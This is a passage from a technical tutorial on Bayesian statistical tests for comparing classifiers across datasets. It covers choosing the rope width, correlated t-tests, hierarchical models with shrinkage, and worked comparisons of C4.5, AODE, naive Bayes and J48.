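At r = 0 the rope contains only exact ties. Scores with many decimals almost never tie, so the rope holds little more than the weight of the pseudo-observation and almost never has the largest total. If r exceeds every difference in the score table, all the weight lies in the rope and P(rope) is 1. Between these extremes, a wider rope contains more of the differences, which makes it easier to claim equivalence and harder to claim a difference.

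### The C4.5 pair at six widths

The table shows the results of the Bayesian sign test on the 14 differences between plain C4.5 and C4.5+m. The prior weight is again s = 0.5, placed in the rope.

| r | C4.5 better | Within the rope | C4.5+m better | P(rope) | P(C4.5+m better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.005 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.0075 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
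| 0.01 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.025 | 0 | 11 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Under the 0.95 rule, the same 14 numbers can lead to any of the three possible conclusions, depending on r. C4.5+m is better if r is below 0.005, the two variants are practically equivalent if r is 0.025, and the test is inconclusive at the widths in between.

The result at r = 0.005 depends on two differences that lie exactly on the edges of the rope, the gain on adult and the loss on iris. The formulas of Benavoli and colleagues count the edges as part of the rope, which gives C4.5+m a probability of 0.90. Corani and colleagues exclude the edges, so both differences fall outside the rope and the probability rises to 0.98, enough for a claim. Computer arithmetic can have the same effect. In standard double precision, 0.768 − 0.763 and 0.936 − 0.931 both come to slightly more than 0.005,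 so a program that starts from the printed AUCs will put both differences outside the rope. Unrounded scores seldom land exactly on an edge.

Using more datasets doesn't remove the dependence on r. For naive Bayes and AODE on 54 datasets, the sign test with a rope of one percentage point gave a P(rope) of 0.71. With a rope of half a point, AODE is better on 33 datasets, naive Bayes is better on four, and 17 differences lie in the rope, so the probability that AODE is practically better rises to about 0.98. The results differ because the gap on ten datasets is between half a point and one point, which puts them inside the wider rope but outside the narrower one.

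The signed-rank test gives more weight to C4.5+m's large gains, so its result changes at a wider rope. Of the 105 pair averages, 77 lie to the right of the rope at r = 0.005, 61 at r = 0.01 and 34 at r = 0.02. The test therefore favours C4.5+m at 0.01 but equivalence at 0.02.

### Fewer false claims of difference

If the true difference is zero, a test of the hypothesis that it is exactly zero gives a false positive whenever chance pushes the result far enough from zero. With a rope, chance must also push the result beyond r. At α = 0.05, the Wilcoxon test wrongly rejects a true null hypothesis in 5% of experiments, however many datasets there are. With a rope of fixed width, false positives become rarer as datasets are added, because chance deviations shrink and are less likely to exceed r.

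Corani and colleagues checked this with simulated classifiers whose true differences they knew. They compared the Wilcoxon test with a hierarchical model that has a rope of 0.01. When the true differences were centred on zero, the Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis in about 5% of the simulations. With the hierarchical model, they never concluded that the classifiers differed, and with 50 datasets they concluded that the classifiers were practically equivalent in about 70% of the simulations.

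They then moved the centre to 0.005, which is inside the rope. With 50 datasets, the Wilcoxon test rejected in about 25% of the simulations, while the model again never declared a difference and declared equivalence in about 40%. The Wilcoxon rejections were correct, since the classifiers did differ, and would mislead only a reader who considers half a percentage point negligible.

The rope lowers power near its edge. When the true centre was 0.015, the model detected the difference less often than the Wilcoxon test did. The two had similar power once the centre was well above 0.02.

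Real results show the same effect. Benavoli and colleagues made 540 pairwise comparisons of five classifiers across 54 datasets, using a t-test adjusted for the overlap between training sets. The test found 199 significant differences. They then computed a posterior that matches this t-test numerically and applied a rope of 0.01 and the 0.95 rule. Of the 199 comparisons, 142 still showed a difference, 51 became undecided, and in six the classifiers were declared equivalent. The posterior contains the same information as the t-test, so the other 57 differences disappeared because of the rope.

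The rope also allowed the Bayesian analysis to declare 74 of the 341 non-significant comparisons equivalent, but 40 of these were between J48 and the closely related J48 graft. Among the other nine pairs, only 34 of 291 non-significant comparisons were declared equivalent, and the rest remained undecided.

### Where the 1% default comes from

Corani and colleagues and Benavoli and colleagues both took the rope from John Kruschke's work on Bayesian data analysis. Following him, Corani and colleagues say that no limits are uniquely correct and that analysts must set them from experience. They call 0.01 a sensible default for accuracy. Benavoli and colleagues call it reasonable for classification but add that other domains may need a different value.

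The argument for ignoring such small differences comes from Hand (2006), who argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that small gains measured in tests may vanish in use, because the problem in the laboratory is rarely the same as the problem in practice. The cases a classifier is later used on often come from a different distribution than its training data, and even the classes may change. For example, a lender may define a defaulting customer as one who is three months behind with repayments, then switch to four months when the economy changes. Researchers also often get better results from the methods they know best, which can produce small differences unrelated to the methods themselves.

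Hand also showed how little the best methods gained over a simple one. On ten randomly selected datasets, he compared linear discriminant analysis, a simple method from the 1930s, with the best result he could find in the literature. Linear discriminant analysis achieved at least 85% of the best method's improvement over always predicting the most common class, and more than 90% on seven of the datasets.

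This is a good reason to have a rope, but it doesn't lead to a figure of 1%, and it doesn't apply equally to every kind of uncertainty. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, agreed with Hand in general but pointed out that researchers can handle unknown error costs and class frequencies by plotting each classifier's expected cost over all combinations of the two. He and Chris Drummond call this plot a cost curve. On a set of Japanese credit data, C4.5 had the lower cost over one part of the range and a one-level decision tree did over the rest. A small difference can then be meaningful, because the plot shows the conditions under which it holds. Holte accepted that shifts in the distribution within a class remained an unsolved problem.

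Other authors have used other widths. The introductory guide to baycomp says that the size of the rope depends on the use case and uses half a percentage point in its example.

### What one point means at different scores

Wainer (2022) objects in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms on multiple data sets* that the 1% default ignores the level of accuracy. A gain of one point is probably negligible at 79% but impressive at 98%, where it removes half of the remaining errors. He also knows of no proposed rope for AUC, F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) or regression error measures, so the value of 0.01 used for the C4.5 variants is borrowed from accuracy. A gain of 0.01 in AUC means that the classifier correctly orders one more positive-negative pair in every hundred, which is a poor guide to the decisions based on its scores.

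A common r makes no sense for regression errors because their scale differs from dataset to dataset. Log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a classifier gave to the true class, has a similar problem because it has no upper limit.

One remedy is to scale the differences. Demšar mentions dividing the difference by the average of the two scores as a simple way to allow for datasets of different difficulty. For accuracy, however, this works against Wainer's objection, because it makes a gain at a high score look smaller. Dividing by the average error has the intended effect. With e₁ and e₂ the error rates of the two classifiers, they are within a relative margin ρ if

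|e₁ − e₂| / [(e₁ + e₂)/2] ≤ ρ.

The table shows a gain of one point at three levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy | Difference | Divided by average score | Divided by average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 61% | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| 79% to 80% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.049 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.667 |

With a relative margin of 10%, the rope is about ±0.04 at 60% accuracy and ±0.001 at 99%. The same formula works for log loss and regression errors because the units cancel.

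For the C4.5 pair, scaling the rope changes which differences count as negligible. For AUC, the distance from a perfect score, 1 − AUC, can replace the error rate. With a margin of 10%, eight datasets are within the rope and C4.5+m is better on six. These are the same counts as at r = 0.01, so P(rope) is again 0.75, but two datasets have swapped places. The gain of 0.033 on cmc is now negligible because both variants are far from perfect there, and the gain of 0.009 on voting now counts as a real improvement.

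Relative margins cause problems at or near a perfect score. On mushroom, both variants have a perfect score, so the formula gives 0/0 and the analyst has to declare a tie by hand. Near a perfect score, the margin can also be smaller than the noise. If one classifier makes five errors on 1,000 test cases and another makes six, their error rates differ by 18%.

Hand's table shows that the two ways of scaling can give opposite results. On the segmentation dataset, linear discriminant analysis has an error rate of 0.083 and the best method 0.014. On the Pima diabetes dataset, the rates are 0.221 and 0.198. By share of the achievable improvement, linear discriminant analysis does better on segmentation (91%) than on Pima (85%). By ratio of errors, it does far worse on segmentation, where it makes nearly six times as many errors as the best method, compared with 1.1 times as many on Pima.

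Whether a ratio of error rates or an absolute margin is appropriate depends on how stable the problem is. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to his critics, Hand accepted that a ratio might be sensible for reading zip codes, where he imagined that the distributions hardly change. By his argument, an absolute margin seems better for credit scoring, where the distributions do change, because the shift can easily outweigh a reduction in errors from 1.4% to 0.8%.

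### A threshold from the variation between samples

Another approach is to measure how much a classifier's error rate varies anyway and to treat smaller differences as irrelevant. Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, split each dataset into two halves, trained each algorithm on one half, tested it on the other, and then swapped them. For algorithm a on dataset i, the change in error is

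δ = |e(train on half 1, test on half 2) − e(train on half 2, test on half 1)|.

The median δ over all datasets, using the three best algorithms on each, was 0.0112. The median gap between the error on the unseen half and the error that cross-validation predicted from the training half was 0.0134. He took the smaller figure as his threshold. As a check, he looked at a Kaggle contest on telling cats from dogs, which scored every entry on a public and a private test set. Among the top 50 entries, the median gap between the two scores was 0.0068. He treats this as a lower bound because the two sets overlapped.

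With the threshold of 0.0112, his Bayesian model gave each pair of the three best algorithms (random forests, gradient boosting and a support vector machine) a probability between 0.64 and 0.83 of being practically equivalent. Halving the threshold to 0.0056 lowered these probabilities to between 0.33 and 0.51. At the full threshold, a version of the model less sensitive to outliers gave a probability of about 1 for all three pairs, so the choice of model mattered as much as the choice of threshold.

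This threshold comes from measurements and agrees well with the 1% default, but it depends on the size of the datasets. If a classifier has an error rate of 10% and each half contains 1,000 cases, random variation in the test cases alone gives a median change of about 0.009. With 100,000 cases in each half, it is about 0.0009. A threshold from small public datasets is therefore too wide for a company that tests on millions of cases.

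The comparison also has a logical gap, because 0.0112 is the change in one classifier's error between two samples, while the rope applies to the difference between two classifiers. Classifiers tested on the same sample tend to misclassify the same cases, so their error rates rise and fall together. One may therefore be half a point better on nearly every sample, even though both error rates move by a full point between samples. Anyone who uses the better classifier would benefit from that difference.

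### The local rope

In his 2022 paper, Wainer proposes a separate margin for each dataset, which he calls the local rope. It comes from the spread of the results over the folds of cross-validation. With μ₁ and μ₂ the mean scores of the two algorithms and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of their fold scores, the dataset counts as a tie if

|μ₁ − μ₂| ≤ d_min × √[(σ₁² + σ₂²)/2].

If both algorithms used the same folds, the standard deviation of the fold-by-fold differences replaces the square root. Wainer sets d_min to 0.4, or to 0.2 for ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation.

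His example compares LightGBM and XGBoost, two programs that build ensembles of decision trees, on the cmc dataset. Their mean accuracies over four folds are 0.525 and 0.524. LightGBM leads by 1.6 and 2.2 points on two folds and trails by 1.6 and 1.9 points on the others. The standard deviation of these differences is 2.13 points, so the local rope extends 0.4 × 2.13 = 0.85 points on each side of zero. The mean difference of 0.1 points falls inside the rope, so the result is a tie.

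The value of 0.4 comes from a power calculation. To detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations with a 30% risk of each type of error, a t-test needs about 30 results per algorithm, or 15 if the folds are paired. Ordinary cross-validation gives three to ten, so it cannot reliably detect smaller effects.

This calculation treats the fold results as independent, but their training sets overlap. Under the usual correction, which Benavoli and colleagues also apply, the 100 results from ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation carry only about as much information as eight independent results. The threshold of 0.2 for that design is therefore too low.

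A more basic problem is that the local rope measures noise rather than practical importance. On a small dataset where the fold scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the local rope is 0.06 wide, so a gap of five points counts as a tie. Such a gap could matter a great deal, and the data are better described as inconclusive. A researcher who counts these ties as evidence of equivalence would find more equivalence by running noisier experiments. The local rope is more useful for deciding which wins to ignore.

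### A rope on the probability of winning

Wainer also proposes a margin on the probability that one algorithm beats another on a dataset, which works for any metric, including regression errors. He uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method for ranking players in tournaments, which gives each algorithm i a strength w_i and estimates the probability that i beats j as w_i/(w_i + w_j). Two algorithms are practically equivalent if this probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, though he admits that these limits are somewhat arbitrary.

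Showing equivalence with the rope takes many datasets. For two algorithms compared only with each other, the 95% interval for the probability would need about 380 datasets to fit between 0.45 and 0.55. The model needs fewer because it also uses comparisons with the other algorithms. Even so, in Wainer's experiments no pair reached a 0.95 probability of equivalence in any sample of 20, 50 or 100 datasets. With 16 algorithms on 132 datasets, eight of the 120 pairs reached it.

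It also ignores the size of the differences. Two classifiers that each lead by 0.10 on half the datasets count as equivalent, because each has a 0.5 probability of winning. If A leads B by 0.001 on every dataset, A's probability is close to 1, and the two will not count as equivalent however much data you collect.

### Choosing r in practice

The best basis for r is the cost of using the better classifier. Suppose that classifier A is more accurate than B but costs c more per case to run, and that each error costs v. A is worth using only if it reduces the error rate by more than

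r = c/v.

If A costs an extra $5,000 a year for 200,000 cases, c is $0.025 per case. If an error costs $2 on average, r is 0.0125. If a missed tumour costs far more than a false alarm, accuracy is the wrong score, and the analyst can instead use the average cost per case and set r in dollars per case.

The margin r and the 0.95 threshold are separate choices. The margin sets how large a difference must be to matter, and the threshold reflects how serious a wrong declaration would be.

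Analysts should choose r, and state their reason for it, before they see the results. In the C4.5 example, someone who wanted to promote C4.5+m could choose r = 0.004, and someone who wanted to show that tuning is a waste of time could choose r = 0.025. Both values look reasonable on their own. The same rule applies to the margin in an equivalence test.

If r varies between datasets, as with relative margins, the sign test needs no changes, because it uses only how many differences fall below, inside and above the rope. The signed-rank test averages differences from different datasets, so they must share a scale. Dividing each difference by its dataset's margin puts them on the same scale, and the rope then runs from −1 to 1.

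Researchers who publish a benchmark usually don't know what their readers will use the classifiers for, so they can't derive r from a cost. Corani and colleagues advise anyone unsure about the limits to show how the results vary with the width. They do this for J48 and J48 graft. The Wilcoxon test finds a significant difference because J48 graft is slightly better on most datasets, but the hierarchical model gives a P(rope) of 1.00 with both r = 0.01 and r = 0.005, so the finding of equivalence doesn't depend on the default.

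For most pairs, a paper can report the range of widths that supports each conclusion. For the C4.5 pair under the sign test, it could report that C4.5+m is better for any r below 0.005, that the two variants are practically equivalent for any r of about 0.021 or more, and that the 14 datasets are inconclusive in between. Readers who know how large a difference matters to them can then find the conclusion that applies.

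## Adding the uncertainty of each dataset's score

The rank tests and the Bayesian signed-rank test treat every score in the table as exact, but a cross-validated score is only an estimate. Corani and colleagues measured the error using simulated classifiers whose true differences in accuracy they knew. Even after ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation, the measured difference had a mean squared error of 0.00036. This is a root mean squared error of 0.019, nearly twice the default rope of 0.01.

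Suppose B is better than A by 0.005 on every dataset, and the error in the measured difference is normal with a standard deviation of 0.019. A will then get the better rank on about 40% of the datasets. Tests of exact equality remain valid, because the noise favours neither classifier, but they lose power.

When the analysis uses a rope, noise also biases the result. Suppose the true differences are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.008, so that 79% of them lie within 0.01 of zero. With noise, the measured differences have a standard deviation of 0.021, and only 37% lie within 0.01 of zero. A method that treats the measured differences as exact will underestimate how often the classifiers are practically the same.

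### Why more runs don't remove the noise

In ten-fold cross-validation, each case belongs to nine of the ten training sets, so a few misleading cases affect nearly every fold. Further runs reshuffle the same cases, so they can't show what score a different sample would have given.

Suppose each of n results has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

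Adding more results shrinks the second term, but the first stays at ρσ². The usual sample variance s² also underestimates σ², averaging σ²(1 − ρ), because correlated results lie close together. Correcting for both effects gives s²[1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ)] as the estimated variance of the mean.

This formula needs a value for ρ, which has no unbiased estimator. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, got around the problem with an approximation. They assumed that the result on a test case depends on the case and the size of the training set, but not on which cases the training set contains. The correlation between two random splits is then the share of the data in the test set, n_test/(n_test + n_train), and the corrected t-statistic is

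t = x̄ / [s √(1/n + n_test/n_train)],

where x̄ is the mean difference between the two classifiers. The ordinary t-test has only 1/n under the root.

For ten-fold cross-validation, n_test/n_train is 1/9. A single run gives 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.211, so its ten results are as informative as 4.7 independent ones. Ten runs give 1/100 + 1/9 = 0.121, equivalent to 8.3 independent results, and no number of runs can be equivalent to more than nine.

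On the anneal dataset, AODE beat naive Bayes by a mean of 0.0194 across 100 results, with a standard deviation of 0.0158. The correction lowers the ordinary t-statistic from 12.3 to 3.52, which gives a p-value of 0.00065.

Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction by drawing 500 samples of 300 cases from a letter-recognition dataset of 20,000 cases. They compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour rule, which they handicapped so that the two performed about equally well. With α at 10%, the uncorrected test on repeated splits rejected true null hypotheses far too often. In their wider simulations, the corrected test's error rate was close to the nominal rate or slightly below it.

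The correction is still a rule of thumb. It should work best for classifiers that change little when the training set changes, and decision trees often change a lot. The argument for it also assumes random splits, whereas the folds within one cross-validation run share no test cases. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but use the correction because it has become standard. If the true correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the standard error from ten runs would be about 1.5 times what the formula gives.

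### The Bayesian correlated t-test

The Bayesian correlated t-test applies the same correction to one dataset. It assumes that the n differences come from a multivariate normal distribution with a common mean, a common variance and a correlation fixed at the value above. With a suitably uninformative prior, the posterior for the mean difference is a Student distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. It has n − 1 degrees of freedom, centre x̄ and scale s√(1/n + n_test/n_train).

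On anneal, the posterior is centred on a lead of 0.0194 for AODE, and its scale is 0.0055. The rope's edge at 0.01 is 1.7 scale units below the centre, so the probability that AODE is better by more than 0.01 is about 0.954. This barely passes the 0.95 rule, even though the p-value is below 0.001.

Here P(rope) is the probability that the mean difference lies in the rope, unlike in the tests across many datasets. On squash-unstored, AODE leads by 5.6 percentage points, but the test gives it only a 0.788 probability of being better by more than one point. The probability that the difference lies in the rope is 0.086, and the probability that naive Bayes is better by more than one point is 0.126. The signed-rank test still treats this 5.6-point lead as exact. The lead is one of the six of over 5 points that helped AODE so much in that test.

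Benavoli and colleagues used this test for the 540 comparisons described earlier, in which the rope left 142 of the 199 significant differences standing. Sorting their results by pair shows how many of the 54 datasets remained undecided:

| Pair | Equivalent | One better | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| naive Bayes, AODE | 7 | 14 | 33 |
| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 7 | 6 | 41 |
| AODE, J48 | 7 | 14 | 33 |
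| hidden naive Bayes, J48 | 3 | 17 | 34 |
| J48, J48 graft | 42 | 1 | 11 |
| All ten pairs | 80 | 142 | 318 |

The test was conclusive for only 41% of the comparisons, although each used 100 cross-validation results. The datasets can still support a conclusion together, since many weak results can combine into strong evidence, but the analysis has to account for the uncertainty in each measured difference.

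### The hierarchical model

Corani and colleagues built a model that does this. It has three levels.

At the lowest level of the model, the n differences between the two classifiers' fold results on dataset i come from a multivariate normal distribution with mean δ_i, standard deviation σ_i and correlation ρ, which is 0.1 for ten-fold cross-validation. The true difference δ_i is the average difference a researcher would get by repeatedly drawing new data of the same size, training both classifiers and testing them on a large test set. Each dataset has its own σ_i, so the model can treat a difference from a small, erratic dataset as less certain than one from a large, stable dataset.

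The middle level describes how the true differences vary across datasets:

δ_1, …, δ_N ~ Student(δ₀, σ₀, ν).

δ₀ is the average difference over the whole population of datasets, σ₀ is the spread around it, and ν is the number of degrees of freedom. With a small ν the distribution has heavy tails, so a few datasets with extreme differences have limited influence on δ₀ and σ₀. Above about 30 it is practically normal.

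The top level holds the priors:

| Unknown | Prior |
|---|---|
| δ₀ | uniform from −1 to 1 |
| σ₀ | uniform from 0 to 1,000 times the standard deviation of the measured mean differences |
| each σ_i | uniform from 0 to 1,000 times the average standard deviation of the fold results |
| ν | Gamma(α, β), with α uniform from 0.5 to 5 and β uniform from 0.05 to 0.15 |

The limits on δ₀ suit scores between 0 and 1, such as accuracy and AUC. Other measures may need different limits.

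With 54 datasets the model has 113 unknowns, and no formula gives their joint posterior, so Corani and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method moves step by step from one set of values for the unknowns to another. The rule for the steps ensures that, in the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They wrote the model in Stan, a programming language for this kind of inference.

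The chain supplies 4,000 draws of δ₀, σ₀ and ν, and each draw defines a Student distribution for the true difference on a new dataset. For each draw, the program computes how much of that distribution lies to the left of the rope, inside it and to the right. It then counts how often each of these three regions is the most probable, as the sign test does. *Is the Best Better?* (2020) brought the same model and counting method to natural language processing.

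A Student distribution is continuous, so the model gives some probability to losses that did not occur on any dataset in the sample, whereas the Bayesian sign test gave them none in the C4.5 example. But the model assumes that the true differences follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, which would be doubtful for differences as lopsided as those between C4.5 and C4.5+m. Corani and colleagues leave a version without this assumption to future work.

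The priors on the standard deviations hardly matter. Corani and colleagues lowered the upper limits from 1,000 to 100 times the observed values and got the same posteriors. The prior on ν matters more. When they replaced their flexible prior with a fixed Gamma(2, 0.1), the probability that hidden naive Bayes is practically better than J48 rose from 0.87 to 0.95. They prefer the flexible prior because it generally fits the data better. Benavoli and colleagues report 0.91 for the same two classifiers on the same datasets, so a probability close to 0.95 should not decide a claim by itself.

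### Shrinkage

The model estimates all the true differences together, so the results on each dataset influence the estimates for the others. It pulls each measured difference towards the overall mean, an effect that statisticians call shrinkage. Corani and colleagues derive a formula for a simplified case in which all the datasets are equally noisy:

estimate of δ_i = w x̄_i + (1 − w) x̄,  w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ_n²).

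Here x̄_i is the measured difference on dataset i, x̄ is the average over all datasets, and σ_n is the standard error of each measured difference. When the measurements are precise, w is close to 1 and the estimates stay close to the measured differences, but when the noise is much larger than the spread of the true differences, w is close to 0 and every estimate is close to the average.

Four invented datasets have measured differences of −0.026, 0.004, 0.016 and 0.046, each with a standard error of 0.02. The mean is 0.010 and the variance of the measured differences is 0.00067. Noise accounts for 0.02² = 0.00040 of this variance, which leaves roughly 0.00027 for the true spread σ₀². The weight w is therefore 0.00027/0.00067 = 0.40.

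| Dataset | Measured difference | Calculation | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.026 | 0.4 × (−0.026) + 0.6 × 0.010 | −0.004 |
| 2 | +0.004 | 0.4 × 0.004 + 0.6 × 0.010 | +0.008 |
| 3 | +0.016 | 0.4 × 0.016 + 0.6 × 0.010 | +0.012 |
| 4 | +0.046 | 0.4 × 0.046 + 0.6 × 0.010 | +0.024 |

The first classifier appeared to win by 2.6 points on dataset 1, but the estimate now lies inside a rope of 0.01. If the standard error on dataset 1 were 0.005, its weight would be 0.91 and its estimate would be −0.023, well outside the rope. The full model makes this distinction because it gives each dataset its own σ_i.

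Corani and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the shrunken estimates is w times that of the measured differences. This holds for any shape of the distribution of true differences, as long as the model uses the correct mean and variance for that distribution. They checked this by simulating true differences, half close to 0.005 and half close to 0.020. A Student distribution can't match the two peaks this produces.

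| Datasets | Squared error, measured differences | Squared error, shrunken estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00036 | 0.00017 |
| 10 | 0.00036 | 0.00014 |
| 50 | 0.00036 | 0.00012 |

Adding datasets doesn't change the error of the measured differences, because each one uses only its own dataset, but it reduces the error of the shrunken estimates by improving the estimate of the mean and spread.

The estimates are closer to the truth on average over datasets, but in this simulation they barely separate the datasets with a negligible difference from those with a meaningful one. The two peaks are 0.015 apart, less than the typical measurement error of 0.019. By the formula, w would be about 0.14, so the estimates for the two groups would centre on roughly 0.0115 and 0.0135.

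A second experiment used artificial data from three functions devised by Jerome Friedman. Corani and colleagues created 54 settings by varying the sample size, the noise and the number of irrelevant features. They measured the true difference between linear discriminant analysis and a decision tree in each setting by training both on 500 fresh samples and testing them on 5,000 cases each time. Linear discriminant analysis was better by more than 0.01 in 65% of the settings. They then gave the model cross-validation results from 36 settings at a time, and shrinkage reduced the squared error of the estimated differences by about 60%.

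The model's better estimates did not give it more power than the Wilcoxon test. It identified linear discriminant analysis as better in 27.5% of the 200 repetitions, and the Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis in 28%. In another 44%, the model's probability that linear discriminant analysis was better was at least three times that of either alternative. The model wrongly favoured the rope by that margin in 2%.

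### Where the two Bayesian analyses disagree

Benavoli and colleagues ran the signed-rank test and the hierarchical model on the same 54 datasets with a rope of 0.01. Each cell gives the probabilities for the first classifier, the rope and the second classifier, in that order.

| Pair | Signed-rank test | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| naive Bayes, AODE | 0.000 / 0.103 / 0.897 | 0 / 0.28 / 0.72 |
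| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.001 / 0.956 / 0.042 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| AODE, J48 | 0.911 / 0.026 / 0.063 | 0.46 / 0.51 / 0.03 |
| AODE, J48 graft | 0.892 / 0.035 / 0.073 | 0.41 / 0.56 / 0.03 |
| hidden naive Bayes, J48 | 0.966 / 0.015 / 0.019 | 0.91 / 0.07 / 0.02 |
| hidden naive Bayes, J48 graft | 0.955 / 0.020 / 0.025 | 0.92 / 0.05 / 0.03 |

The signed-rank test and the hierarchical model disagree most about AODE and the two versions of J48. The signed-rank test gives AODE a 0.911 probability of being practically better than J48, while the hierarchical model gives this a probability of 0.46 and the rope 0.51. Benavoli and colleagues attribute the disagreement to noise. The signed-rank test uses only the mean difference on each dataset, whereas the hierarchical model also uses the variation and correlation between folds. They infer that when the two analyses differ substantially, the cross-validation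 estimates must vary a lot.

Noise is probably part of the reason. The correlated t-test was undecided between AODE and J48 on 33 of the 54 datasets, and shrinkage can move uncertain leads from outside the rope to inside it. But the test was also undecided between hidden naive Bayes and J48 on 34 datasets, and the two analyses nearly agree on that pair. Noise probably matters more when the typical difference is close to the edge of the rope, where a small shift changes the most common outcome.

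The analyses also summarize the data differently. A few large wins carry a lot of weight in the signed-rank test. The hierarchical model, like the sign test, describes the difference on a single new dataset, and its heavy tails limit the influence of extreme datasets. For naive Bayes and AODE, the probability of the rope was 0.71 in the sign test, 0.10 in the signed-rank test and 0.28 in the hierarchical model. The sign test and the signed-rank test use the same 54 numbers, so fold noise can't explain the gap between them. The different summaries may also explain some of the disagreement about AODE and J48, and running the sign test on that pair would help to show how much.

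Under the 0.95 rule, neither analysis leads to a decision between AODE and J48. By the same rule, hidden naive Bayes is better than both versions of J48 in the signed-rank test, but the hierarchical model leads to no decision for either pair.

### When the extra cost is worth paying

In 2017, the hierarchical model took about three minutes on an ordinary computer to compare one pair of classifiers across 54 datasets with 100 results each. The signed-rank test took less than a second. Benavoli and colleagues prefer the hierarchical model because it uses all the available information, but they recommend the signed-rank test for jobs that need hundreds of comparisons, such as selecting features or discarding weak algorithms during a search.

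Three minutes per pair is little time when a paper compares only a few classifiers, because ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation on 54 datasets already require 5,400 training runs per classifier. Comparing all 253 pairs of 23 classifiers one after another would take nearly 13 hours at the 2017 speed, so a researcher might run the model only on the pairs that matter to the paper's claims.

The hierarchical model is more likely to change the answer when the noise in a dataset's score is large relative to the rope. A researcher can check this by computing the standard error, s√(1/n + n_test/n_train), for each dataset. With 100 results from ten-fold cross-validation, fold differences with a standard deviation of 0.06 give a standard error of 0.021, about twice the default rope, so the hierarchical model is worth running. If the standard deviation is 0.005, the standard error is 0.0017, and the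 simpler tests lose little by treating the scores as exact.

The hierarchical model also needs the individual fold results for both classifiers, on the same folds. Demšar's C4.5 table contains only one AUC per cell, so nobody can run the model on it. If researchers publish their fold results along with the averages, readers can use either analysis.

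## Both analyses applied to the same results

Two papers by Benavoli and colleagues together apply both kinds of analysis to naive Bayes, AODE, hidden naive Bayes and J48 on 54 datasets. The paper on mean-ranks tests gives the classifiers' average ranks, and the tutorial gives Wilcoxon p-values and posterior probabilities. Both estimate accuracy with ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation in WEKA, a machine-learning program.

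The two papers don't use exactly the same scores, however. On anneal, AODE leads naive Bayes by 1.57 points in the mean-ranks paper and by 1.94 in the tutorial. Several dataset names in the tutorial's table also seem to be shifted by one row. The table has AODE leading by 7.27 points on ecoli, where the mean-ranks paper has naive Bayes slightly ahead. In the mean-ranks paper, AODE leads by 7.61 points on eucalyptus, the next dataset in its list.

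The misplaced names don't affect the tests, but the differences in scores change the p-values. For naive Bayes against hidden naive Bayes, the Wilcoxon p-value is 0.0002 in the mean-ranks paper and 0.001 in the tutorial. For hidden naive Bayes against J48, the tutorial's p-value is 0.067, while the accuracies in the mean-ranks paper give about 0.12. In the comparison below, the rank gaps come from one version of the experiment and the remaining columns from the other, so small disagreements between them may be due to the different scores.

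### Six pairs side by side

The average ranks, where 1 is best, are 2.11 for AODE, 2.32 for hidden naive Bayes, 2.48 for J48 and 3.08 for naive Bayes. The Friedman statistic is 16.9, above the critical value of 7.81, and the CD at the 5% level is 0.64. The CD diagram therefore has one bar from AODE to J48 and another from J48 to naive Bayes.

The posterior probabilities come from the Bayesian signed-rank test with a rope of 0.01, and the last column applies the 0.95 rule.

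| Pair | Rank gap | Nemenyi | Wilcoxon p | P(first better) | P(rope) | P(second better) | Bayesian decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive Bayes, AODE | 0.97 | different | <0.001 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 | none |
| naive Bayes, hidden naive Bayes | 0.76 | different | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | hidden naive Bayes better |
| naive Bayes, J48 | 0.60 | not separated | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 | none |
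| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.21 | not separated | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 | equivalent |
| AODE, J48 | 0.37 | not separated | 0.077 | 0.911 | 0.026 | 0.063 | none |
| hidden naive Bayes, J48 | 0.16 | not separated | 0.067 | 0.966 | 0.015 | 0.019 | hidden naive Bayes better |

The Nemenyi test and the Wilcoxon test with Holm's correction both separate naive Bayes from AODE and from hidden naive Bayes, but separate no other pairs. The Bayesian analysis agrees with them on only one of these pairs, naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, and leads to two conclusions that the tests don't.

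One of those claims is that AODE and hidden naive Bayes are equivalent. They share a bar in the diagram and have a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.654, but neither result shows whether they are equivalent. A P(rope) of 0.956 makes practical equivalence the most probable outcome, but not a certain one. Their accuracies in the mean-ranks paper are within one point of each other on 27 datasets. Hidden naive Bayes leads by more than a point on 16 and AODE on 11, and the gap on monks1 is 14.6 points.

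The other claim is that hidden naive Bayes is better than J48, although they have the smallest rank gap in the table. In the same accuracies, hidden naive Bayes wins on 27 datasets, J48 wins on 26 and they tie on one, so a method that only counts wins has almost no difference to detect. But hidden naive Bayes wins by 5.8 points on average, and J48 by only 2.8. The signed-rank test takes the size of the wins into account, while the Bayesian sign test on these accuracies gives hidden naive Bayes a probability of only about 0.8.

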